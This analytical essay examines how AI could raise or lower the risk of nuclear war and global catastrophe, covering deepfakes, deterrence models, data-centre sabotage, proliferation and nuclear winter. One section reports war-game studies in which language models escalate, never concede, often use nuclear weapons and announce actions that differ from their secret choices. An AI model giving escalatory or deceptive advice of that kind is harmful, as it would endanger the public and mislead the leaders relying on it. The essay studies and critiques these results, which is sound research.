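Leaders in a crisis also watch the news, and so do the voters and generals who put pressure on them. While India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft in May 2025, several Indian news outlets repeated a deepfake in which a Pakistani army spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The deepfake was an altered video of an older press conference.

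Much of the other false content did not require AI. People passed off old footage and video game clips as combat, and Indian television channels reported attacks on the Pakistani port of Karachi that never happened. No public evidence shows that the deepfake changed a military decision. Pakistan's commanders knew how many jets they had lost. Indians who believed the video would have thought their side was doing well, which could have made them more willing to stop or more eager to continue. A fake massacre would probably have been more dangerous than a fake confession, because it would have created pressure for revenge.

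The Arms Control Association says, in a warning about weapons that use AI-enabled targeting, that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during this war. It gives no evidence that AI planned the attack, so the case shows how a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces, but not that AI caused that threat.

AI could also help governments and journalists expose false content. For instance, it could take only minutes to match a supposed combat video to the old footage it came from. AI is less reliable at recognising new fakes, as the Brennan Center's tests of chatbots showed.

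AI could make messages between governments faster and clearer. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Nikita Khrushchev's long letter of October 26, 1962 took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Most of the delay came from encoding, sending and translating it, and AI could now produce a draft translation in seconds. Speed is valuable, since the experts Williams and colleagues surveyed thought a secure network for leaders would remove a quarter of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. But mistranslating "we may have to respond" as "we will respond" would make a warning sound like a decision. Convincing fake voices could also make a president doubt a genuine call from a rival, especially outside an official hotline.

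### Simulated crises played by language models

How language models approach a crisis matters if leaders and their staff ask them for advice. Researchers have tested this mainly by having models play war games. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models led invented countries. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and a few games ended with models using nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

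In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play crisis games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a dispute over an ally, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

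In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. A random "accident" sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

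At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. A model's game against itself counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Nuclear alert or demonstration | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
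| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases of all-out war, and only Gemini's was deliberate. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

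The models never made concessions, which Payne suggests may be due to their training or to their treating any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins, however many people have died. The models' instructions also encouraged boldness, for example by warning in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win might well escalate under these rules.

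Jensen and colleagues instead asked models for single decisions. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

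In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The main measure, the nuclear-option rate, is the share of responses in which the model recommended a nuclear threat or attack.

| Measure, escalation scenarios | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or attack, by model | 8% (ERNIE) | 23% (GLM) |
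| Nuclear attack alone, by model | 0% (Claude) | 1.9% (Gemini) |
| Nuclear threat or attack, by country advised | 10% (United States) | 31% (North Korea) |
| Prompts with the same answer all five times, by model | 25% (DeepSeek) | 72% (Gemini) |

The models were often inconsistent. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once could get a misleading idea of what the model usually recommends. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%, yet it also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

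Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly increased how often three models recommended a nuclear option, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The difference between countries was larger, but it isn't necessarily bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that accounts for this policy should give Pakistan and India different advice.

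Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but in the benchmark no model recommended a nuclear attack in more than 2% of responses. Part of the gap exists because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a single game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance in each turn would mean a 28% chance of at least one nuclear attack over 16 turns if the turns were independent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the scenarios, instructions and rules.

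### Why a rate in a game is not a probability in the world

Payne's 95% is the share of games with nuclear use when these models made every decision under these rules in crises that Payne designed to be dangerous. To estimate the risk that AI advice adds in the real world, an analyst would need something more like this:

added risk per year = annual probability of a crisis × share of crises in which leaders use AI advice × change in the probability of nuclear use caused by the advice

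Suppose the probability of a crisis is 2% a year, the value Barrett and colleagues considered most likely for the United States and Russia. Suppose leaders use AI advice in half of all crises, and the advice raises the probability of nuclear use in those crises by one percentage point. AI would then add 0.01 percentage points of risk a year. Replacing the one-point increase with the game's 95% would give 0.95 points a year, 95 times as much.

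War games between models don't measure any of the three terms. The last term could be negative, because an adviser that usually recommends against escalation might calm an angry leader. It could also be close to zero if leaders ignored the advice or asked for it only to justify what they had already decided.

The games also lack a human baseline. People might also use nuclear weapons often in a game that rewards escalation and kills nobody, so the 95% figure is hard to compare with the eight decades without nuclear use. Payne adds that the record since 1945 may be too short to show how people would behave under enough pressure. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers either, and recommend that future researchers ask experts to respond to the same scenarios.

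The most useful experiment would give teams of officials and officers the same crisis, assign an AI adviser to half of the teams at random, and compare the decisions the teams make. The AI should sometimes be wrong, so that researchers can see whether the teams notice. It should also be the complete system that a government would use, including its documents and instructions, because that system may behave differently from the basic model. Changing the game's rules would also help. If nuclear use fell sharply once escalation no longer won territory, the original rate would mostly have been a result of the rules.

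Such an experiment would need nearly 700 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in nuclear use from 10% to 15% of games. That is far more than researchers could recruit from people with real experience of crises. They could learn more by measuring a more common step, such as putting nuclear forces on alert. Detecting an increase in alerts from 40% to 55% of games would take only about 170 teams in each group, and participants in the Carnegie Endowment's study expected alerts to come early in a crisis.

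## How AI could weaken or strengthen deterrence

Deterrence can fail even when leaders understand a crisis correctly. A leader might attack because he thinks he can destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival uses them, or because he expects to be much weaker in a few years. AI could give leaders either reason, but it could also remove those reasons by helping states hide their weapons or making an attack less likely to work.

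### What a first strike would have to achieve

To remove a rival's second strike, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever they fired back.

Take a state with 200 nuclear missiles. An attacker destroys each one before launch with probability q, and its missile defences stop each survivor with probability d. If the missiles' fates are independent:

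chance that no missile gets through = (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))²⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost 0% | 0.004% | 13% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 90% | 98% |

The last three columns show the chance that nothing gets through. Destroying 95% of an arsenal would be a remarkable military success, but ten missiles would survive on average, and ten warheads on large cities could kill millions of people. Even if it destroyed 99%, an attacker without missile defences would have an 87% chance of being hit at least once.

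Real weapons come in groups. If all 200 missiles were split evenly among ten submarines and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each one, it would have a 90% chance of sinking them all. But a single surviving submarine would carry 20 missiles.

The attacker also has to guess q. A leader whose advisers promise that q is 99.9% might expect an 82% chance of escaping retaliation. If there is a one-in-five chance that an unknown countermeasure has cut q to 95%, the chance of escape falls to about 65%.

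### Could AI make a first strike reliable?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several ways very advanced AI might defeat a nuclear arsenal. It could reveal submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale) adds that AI-assisted research could make missiles so accurate that a first strike would kill fewer civilians, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

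The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make such a strike reliable. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most important mental tasks, but Fearon uses the term to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

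He argues mainly that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse them. The attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. AI could simulate the attack, but the attacker couldn't tell whether the simulation was accurate without real cases to check it against. Hacking the command system would disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

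The defender can also respond by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. Fearon mentions moving missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Even a superintelligence could not predict which route a general will take if the general chooses by tossing a coin. Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely, because a state could use missiles that change course, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Concern about American missile defence seems to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

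AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring. Mobile launchers are very hard to find but easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are. Missile defence also means that a first strike doesn't have to destroy as many weapons. In the table, a defence that stops 90% of missiles helps an attacker as much as raising q from 90% to 99%. In January 2025, the United States announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of its air and missile defences (Perry World House, 2026).

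The disagreement is partly about how certain of success an attacker needs to be. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a state with a large technological lead could probably disarm its opponent in a strike, but couldn't be certain enough of success to justify trying. That seems the most reasonable conclusion from the arguments so far. Fearon's case is weakest before a defender has adapted, since new submarines and launchers take years to build. But the attacker also needs years to build sensors and missiles, and Perry World House notes that armed forces are slow to absorb AI.

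### Fear of a first strike

AI could raise the risk of war without making a disarming strike possible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will attack first.

Imagine a leader who has received a warning of attack and must choose between launching and waiting. Let a be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching looks better when a × L > (1 − a) × C, which means:

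a > C / (C + L)

If most of the arsenal is safe at sea, a leader loses little by waiting. With C at 100 and L at 5, the leader should launch only if at least 95% sure that the attack is real. If AI has exposed the submarines and L rises to 50, the threshold drops to 67%.

In the fault tree for inadvertent war, this would raise the probability that leaders launch after a false alarm. It would also give armies a reason to go on alert earlier. Both changes would increase the frequency of nuclear war. A state that responds by building more weapons could also make a war deadlier.

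Fear of a first strike may also lead states to use AI more dangerously. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second-strike capability. An estimate that treats vulnerable arsenals and risky command systems as independent dangers would therefore understate the chance that a state has both.

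The size of the effect is unknown, and the median forecaster in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected no change in risk if submarines became easier to detect. AI could also lower the risk by designing better decoys or planning less predictable patrols, which would make waiting safer.

AI might strengthen deterrence in conventional war too. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Commanders who suspect that an enemy has hacked their systems may also hesitate to start a complicated operation. But he accepts that adopting AI first could give a state a temporary advantage, for example if China used it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

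### Why a declining state might attack

A state may also go to war because its rival is about to become stronger. Fearon explained how this could happen between rational states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

In a simple version, two states dispute something worth 100 points, and in a war each would lose 10 points from the fighting itself. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance of winning one next year.

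- If it attacks now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points.
- If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from a war, and so will refuse any settlement worth less than that. The declining state can then get at most 40.

The declining state therefore does better by attacking now, although both states would prefer a permanent split that gave it 55 points and its rival 45. Under that split, the declining state would get five points more than from a war today, and the rising state would get 45 instead of 40 − 10 = 30. But the rising state will want more once it is stronger, and nothing can force it to keep a promise to accept 45.

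Let v₁ and v₂ be the declining state's chances of winning now and later, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two sides' costs of war, all as shares of what is at stake. The declining state attacks if v₁ − c₁ > v₂ + c₂, which rearranges to:

v₁ − v₂ > c₁ + c₂

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the states save by staying at peace. In the example, power shifts by 30 points and peace saves only 20. If each state lost 20 points by fighting, peace would save 40 and they could find a settlement.

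The inequality assumes that power shifts quickly. If it shifts over decades, the rising state can offer its rival yearly concessions worth more than the strength the rival loses by waiting. The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds and costs, but real governments often disagree about them.

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the right side, the amount that peace saves. If each state would lose everything at stake in a nuclear war, peace saves 200 points, and no shift can exceed 100. A state with a secure second strike can therefore let a rival grow much richer without having to fight to survive. AI could change this if it threatened the second strike.

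AI could also change this by giving states a less destructive way to attack. Suppose sabotaging a rival's data centres causes the two sides a total loss of 2 points and carries a 3% risk of nuclear war. Adding 3% of the 200-point loss from nuclear war gives an expected loss of 8 points. Suppose also that the attacker's leaders see a 10% chance that advanced AI will shift power by 90 points. The expected shift is 9 points, so by the same rough logic an attack that was sure to stop the rival would be worth the risk. An attack that worked half the time would not be worth it, because it would prevent an expected shift of only 4.5 points.

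### What leaders believe about advanced AI

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can actually do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI can't produce a disarming strike, a government that feared one could still attack a rival's AI programme. Mueller recommends that the country in the lead avoid exaggerating AGI's military power, though he concedes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it when they seek investment.

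These beliefs have some basis. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow quickly if one side automated AI research and each generation of systems helped build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. This inability to commit is also the problem in the bargaining model.

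Governments have taken such fears seriously before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it decided against an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States and Israel have bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. None of those targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both can. These cases are therefore weak evidence that either country would openly attack the other's data centres, and they are less informative about secret sabotage.

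Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and apply it better.

In a risk estimate, a race for advanced AI mainly raises p, the probability of great-power war. An attack on a data centre would itself kill few people, so the increase depends on how often such attacks happen and how often they escalate, and nobody has data on either.

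### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would disable the project, by secretly degrading the training of its models or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe great powers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and make what happens inside them sufficiently visible to rivals.

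In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM's threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the Cold War analogy is backwards, since nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, while MAIM depends on both being able to.

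The last objection is the most convincing. The objection about hundreds of sites applies better to a bombing campaign than to secret sabotage, which might need to spoil only one important training run. But a secret attack is a poor deterrent if the rival mistakes it for a software fault, and it may delay the rival by only a few months.

MAIM could reduce the number of bids for dominance and still increase the number of attacks. If the threat of attack halved the chance of a bid from 30% to 15%, but raised the chance that a bid would provoke an attack from 10% to 40%, the overall chance of an attack would double from 3% to 6%. These figures are invented, and an estimate of MAIM's effect would need real figures for both the chance of a bid and the chance that a bid provokes an attack.

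### Faster races and more resilient ones

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection as Fearon that a faster race to AGI might be safer. In her view the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states know it is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster race would shorten this period and leave less time for miscalculation. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how rivals would react to sanctions or a blockade, and might misread each other less often.

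A faster race shortens the uncertain period, but it lowers the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. Ten uncertain years with a 0.5% annual risk of war give a total risk of 4.9%. Four years at 1% give 3.9%, but four years at 1.5% give 5.9%. In this example, the faster race is safer only if its annual risk stays below about two and a half times that of the slower race.

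Kreps also assumes that governments can at least roughly observe each other's progress, but a state in a race has good reasons to hide its advances. In the opposing chapter, Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. The bargaining model gives another reason for doubt, since a faster shift in power leaves less time for concessions.

RAND has published several alternatives to winning the race at any cost. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology develops. In terms of the inequality, a resilient industry makes sabotage less likely to work, and good countermeasures shrink the shift in power that a rival's breakthrough would cause.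 Both should lower the probability of war. Mazarr's proposal is similar, but adds public commitments by rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment forces a choice between war and defeat. If he is wrong, resilience will be harder to achieve in time.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse, but cooperation can become possible when the game includes dangers to both countries, such as AI that neither can control.

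In this small example, the third column shows the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the view of people who favour racing. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. The last column subtracts an invented 1.5 points for each country that races, to represent a danger that both countries share.

| Our choice | Rival's choice | Our payoff | Our payoff with the shared danger |
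|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Race | Races | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With it, each does better by matching its rival's choice, so holding back makes sense only if it trusts the rival to do the same. This makes inspections and reassurance much more valuable. These games can be used to work out which beliefs would make cooperation rational, but not to estimate the probability of war.

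### Automated nuclear threats

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader might try to make the threat more believable by giving the decision to a machine. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

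This is evidence that automation could be tempting, including for a state that wants to conquer a neighbour. It is weaker evidence about what governments would do, since respondents lose nothing by backing down in a survey and a real cabinet could consult allies and intelligence agencies. A government would also need to convince its rival that the system existed and that nobody would switch it off.

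Even a threat that usually works can be very dangerous. Suppose a target defies an ordinary nuclear threat half the time, and the leader carries out the threat in 2% of those cases. The chance of a nuclear attack is then 1%. If an automated system halves defiance to 25% but attacks in 90% of the cases where the target defies it, the chance rises to 22.5%. To bring the chance back down to 1%, the system would have to reduce defiance to about 1%. Automation would therefore probably raise the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, and its success in some crises could encourage leaders to start others.

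Automating retaliation could have the opposite effect. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and couldn't reach the leadership. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they know their country will retaliate even if they die. That makes leaders less likely to launch by mistake, but adds the risk that the system makes a mistake.

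### Hiding and finding weapons programmes

AI could also change how many states have nuclear weapons. It might help a government design centrifuges and warheads with fewer experts, but it might also help inspectors spot suspicious purchases or buildings. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulate this contest over ten years.

They give each side a score. Technology that helps states build weapons secretly starts at 20, grows along an S-shaped curve and can't exceed 120. Detection starts at 50 and improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. If G is the first score minus the second:

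chance of detecting a programme = 10% + 90% / (1 + e^(0.4G))

Inspectors find 98% of secret programmes when detection is 10 points ahead of the technology for such programmes, and 12% when it is 10 points behind. The result therefore depends mostly on when that technology overtakes detection. With only the usual improvements in detection, this happens after about 6.3 years if AI progress is limited, 4.4 years if it is faster, and 1.1 years if the technology's score initially doubles every seven months.

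Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret weapons programme, which is close to the rate since 1991. In some versions, up to four times as many attempts occur once secrecy has a large advantage. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| | Limited AI | Faster AI | Very fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual improvements in detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
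| Early, large investment in detection | 0.3% | 12% | 32% |
| Usual detection, more states tempted | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Early investment, more states tempted | 0.3% | 12% | 59% |

Very fast AI progress roughly doubles the risk compared with limited progress, from 16% to 33%. If it also leads more states to try, the risk is almost five times as high as with limited progress. Early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk when AI progress is limited, but hardly changes it when progress is very fast, unless the advantage of secrecy also leads more states to try.

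Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. The scores don't measure anything an inspector could check, and the assumption about tempted states accounts for most of the 76%. One of their sensitivity results also seems wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula multiplies the expected number of undetected attempts by one minus that minimum, so the risk should fall by only about 6%. The model also leaves out alliances and rivalries, which largely determine whether a government wants a bomb.

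If a state secretly built nuclear weapons, the increase in the risk of nuclear war would depend on who its enemies were. A tenth nuclear-armed state would raise the number of pairs of such states from 36 to 45. In a risk estimate, successful secret programmes would raise the frequency of nuclear crises and the chance that a regional war kills 10 million people. Better detection should lower both, because fewer states would try to build weapons secretly. But it could also cause some wars, since a government that finds a rival's secret programme may decide to bomb it.

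## From war or collapse to global catastrophe

Most wars and failed states do not become global catastrophes. Of the 95 wars between states that Clauset studied, only the two world wars clearly killed more than 10 million people. By the usual estimates, none of the Task Force's 141 episodes of state breakdown killed that many. An estimate of AI's contribution therefore needs a figure for how often a war or collapse kills that many people, and a separate, much smaller figure for how often one ends in an existential catastrophe.

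Stephen Clare's 2022 model, published under the name poppinfresh, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the smaller figure. Clare puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from great-power war by 2100 at 1–2%, with more than 99% of that risk coming from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

### Clare's model, branch by branch

| Branch | What has to happen | Clare's estimates |
|---|---|---|
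| Future weapons, with a great-power war | States invent them, use them, and cause an existential catastrophe | Over 50%, then 30–70%, then 0.5–25% |
| Future weapons, without a war | The same steps | Over 50%, then 5–30%, then 0.1–15% |
| Nuclear winter | A large nuclear exchange causes a severe winter, and humanity never recovers | About 5% for a severe winter after a large exchange |
| A victor's permanent rule | A totalitarian state takes over the world, and its rule never ends | 1%, then 1% |
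| A second disaster | War leaves humanity weak, and something else finishes it off | About 1 in 10,000 if there is a war |

The historian Ian Morris guessed that the West's capacity to make war grew by a factor of 50 between 1900 and 2000. If that growth started a new pattern, this century should bring weapons at least ten times as destructive as thermonuclear warheads. Clare finds it hard to imagine what they would be, but notes that a researcher in the 1930s could not have foreseen the atomic bomb either.

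Few leaders would deliberately use a weapon that harms everyone, including their own people. Clare therefore expects the danger to come from accidents, or from a losing army that tries something untested. A commenter on the post suggested that a state might also build a weapon that could destroy the world as a deterrent, and that the easiest way to make the threat believable is to intend to carry it out.

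The following values lie within Clare's ranges and show how the two weapons branches combine:

risk with a great-power war = 70% × 50% × 7% = 2.45%

risk without one = 70% × 15% × 4% = 0.42%

Using Clare's 35% estimate for the chance of a great-power war, the overall risk is 1.13%. Ruling out war would lower it by only 0.71 percentage points, because states could still invent and misuse the weapons in peacetime. Each extra percentage point in the probability of war would add about 0.02 points of existential risk.

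These results are very sensitive to the inputs. If there is a war, the risk is 0.075% using the lowest value at each step, and 17.5% using the highest values and assuming invention is certain. Clare expects more research to change some of the probabilities by a factor of ten, but thinks most could change that much without altering the main conclusions. This is a fair defence of the ranking but not of the size of the total, which depends almost entirely on the branch with the least evidence.

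The other branches add far less risk. If there is a war, a victor's permanent rule and a second disaster each have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, so together they add about 0.007 percentage points by 2100. If future weapons account for more than 99% of a 2% total, nuclear winter can add at most about 0.013 points.

AI could change the ranking by making a victor's rule easier to enforce. Clare mentions better surveillance, leaders who live much longer, and states led by AI systems that never die. If these raised both of the 1% estimates to 10%, the probability of permanent rule after a war would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With a 35% chance of war, that would add about 0.35 percentage points to the risk by 2100. The risk of permanent rule also complicates the case for disarmament. Rearming Britain and the United States earlier in the 1930s might have made war more likely, but it would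 also have made a Nazi victory less likely.

Some academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it leaves out feedback loops, such as new weapons making rivals more hostile, which leads them to build more weapons. They also objected that it omits important actors. A smaller state could develop weapons of mass destruction, and a regional quarrel could draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Clare left these actors out mainly for practical reasons, but also thinks most of the risk comes from great powers dealing directly with one another. That second reason is doubtful if future weapons are the main danger, because a small, technologically advanced country might build them first.

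Clare has also estimated the risk by extrapolating from the historical record of war deaths to a war that kills everyone, which gives a probability of just under 1% this century. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) describes this as a simple, rough estimate. It roughly agrees with the model, but it depends on the pattern in past war deaths holding for wars far larger than any on record. In the profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century.

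All these figures concern existential catastrophe, and the ranking looks very different at the threshold of 10 million deaths. Existing weapons can easily kill that many people. Clare gives a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War by 2100. If every war that deadly is between great powers, more than a quarter of great-power wars would pass the 10 million threshold, while at most 3–6% would be existential catastrophes.

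### How bad would a nuclear winter be?

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Rain washes out smoke near the ground within weeks. But if a fire is intense enough to push soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, sunlight heats the soot and keeps it there for years. Cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war, according to the climate research reviewed in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

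*Extinction of the human species* cites a study by Xia and colleagues in which more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It also cites work by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, which predicts less soot and milder effects.

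Both sides of the nuclear winter debate largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much would get there, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found a severe risk, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross notes that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, but also that neither side has been politically neutral. These possible biases are a reason to want independent checks, but they are poor evidence about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

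The US Congress asked for such a check, and the National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling and didn't choose between the rival estimates. It recommended that researchers model a single nuclear detonation and wars with 150, 400 and 2,000 detonations. It also noted that some earlier studies assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely.

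The committee found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Some of the largest gaps in knowledge concern how modern cities burn, what their smoke contains and how people would respond to the damage. Historical city fires may be poor guides because buildings now contain different materials. Rubble may also burn differently from standing buildings.

Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter for decades, thinks the explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. But he says nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he gave at Stanford in October. No American federal agency has started a research programme to fill such gaps. A United Nations panel is still updating the scientific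 assessment, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and Ross expects its report in 2027.

Hot soot may add to the harm from cold and darkness because it destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground as the smoke clears. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations of a regional war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Global ozone falls by 20–25% in an older simulation and by about 40% in a newer one that includes chlorine and bromine from burning cities. With 150 million tonnes, from a global war, the loss peaks at about 75%. These simulations take the amount of soot as given, so they don't settle the main dispute, which is about that amount.

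The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia has an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. Clare lowered this to 5% because the underlying science is controversial. If a severe winter killed 5 billion people, a 5% chance of one would mean 250 million expected deaths, comparable to the toll from the explosions.

The dispute hardly affects the probability that a large nuclear war would kill 10 million people, since the explosions alone would kill that many. It matters much more at higher thresholds, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. In a small exchange, economic damage may matter more than climate effects. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nick Ritchie argues that even limited nuclear use could sharply raise food prices and disrupt water, power and finance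 far from the blasts. A war that directly killed a few hundred thousand people might become a catastrophe in this way.

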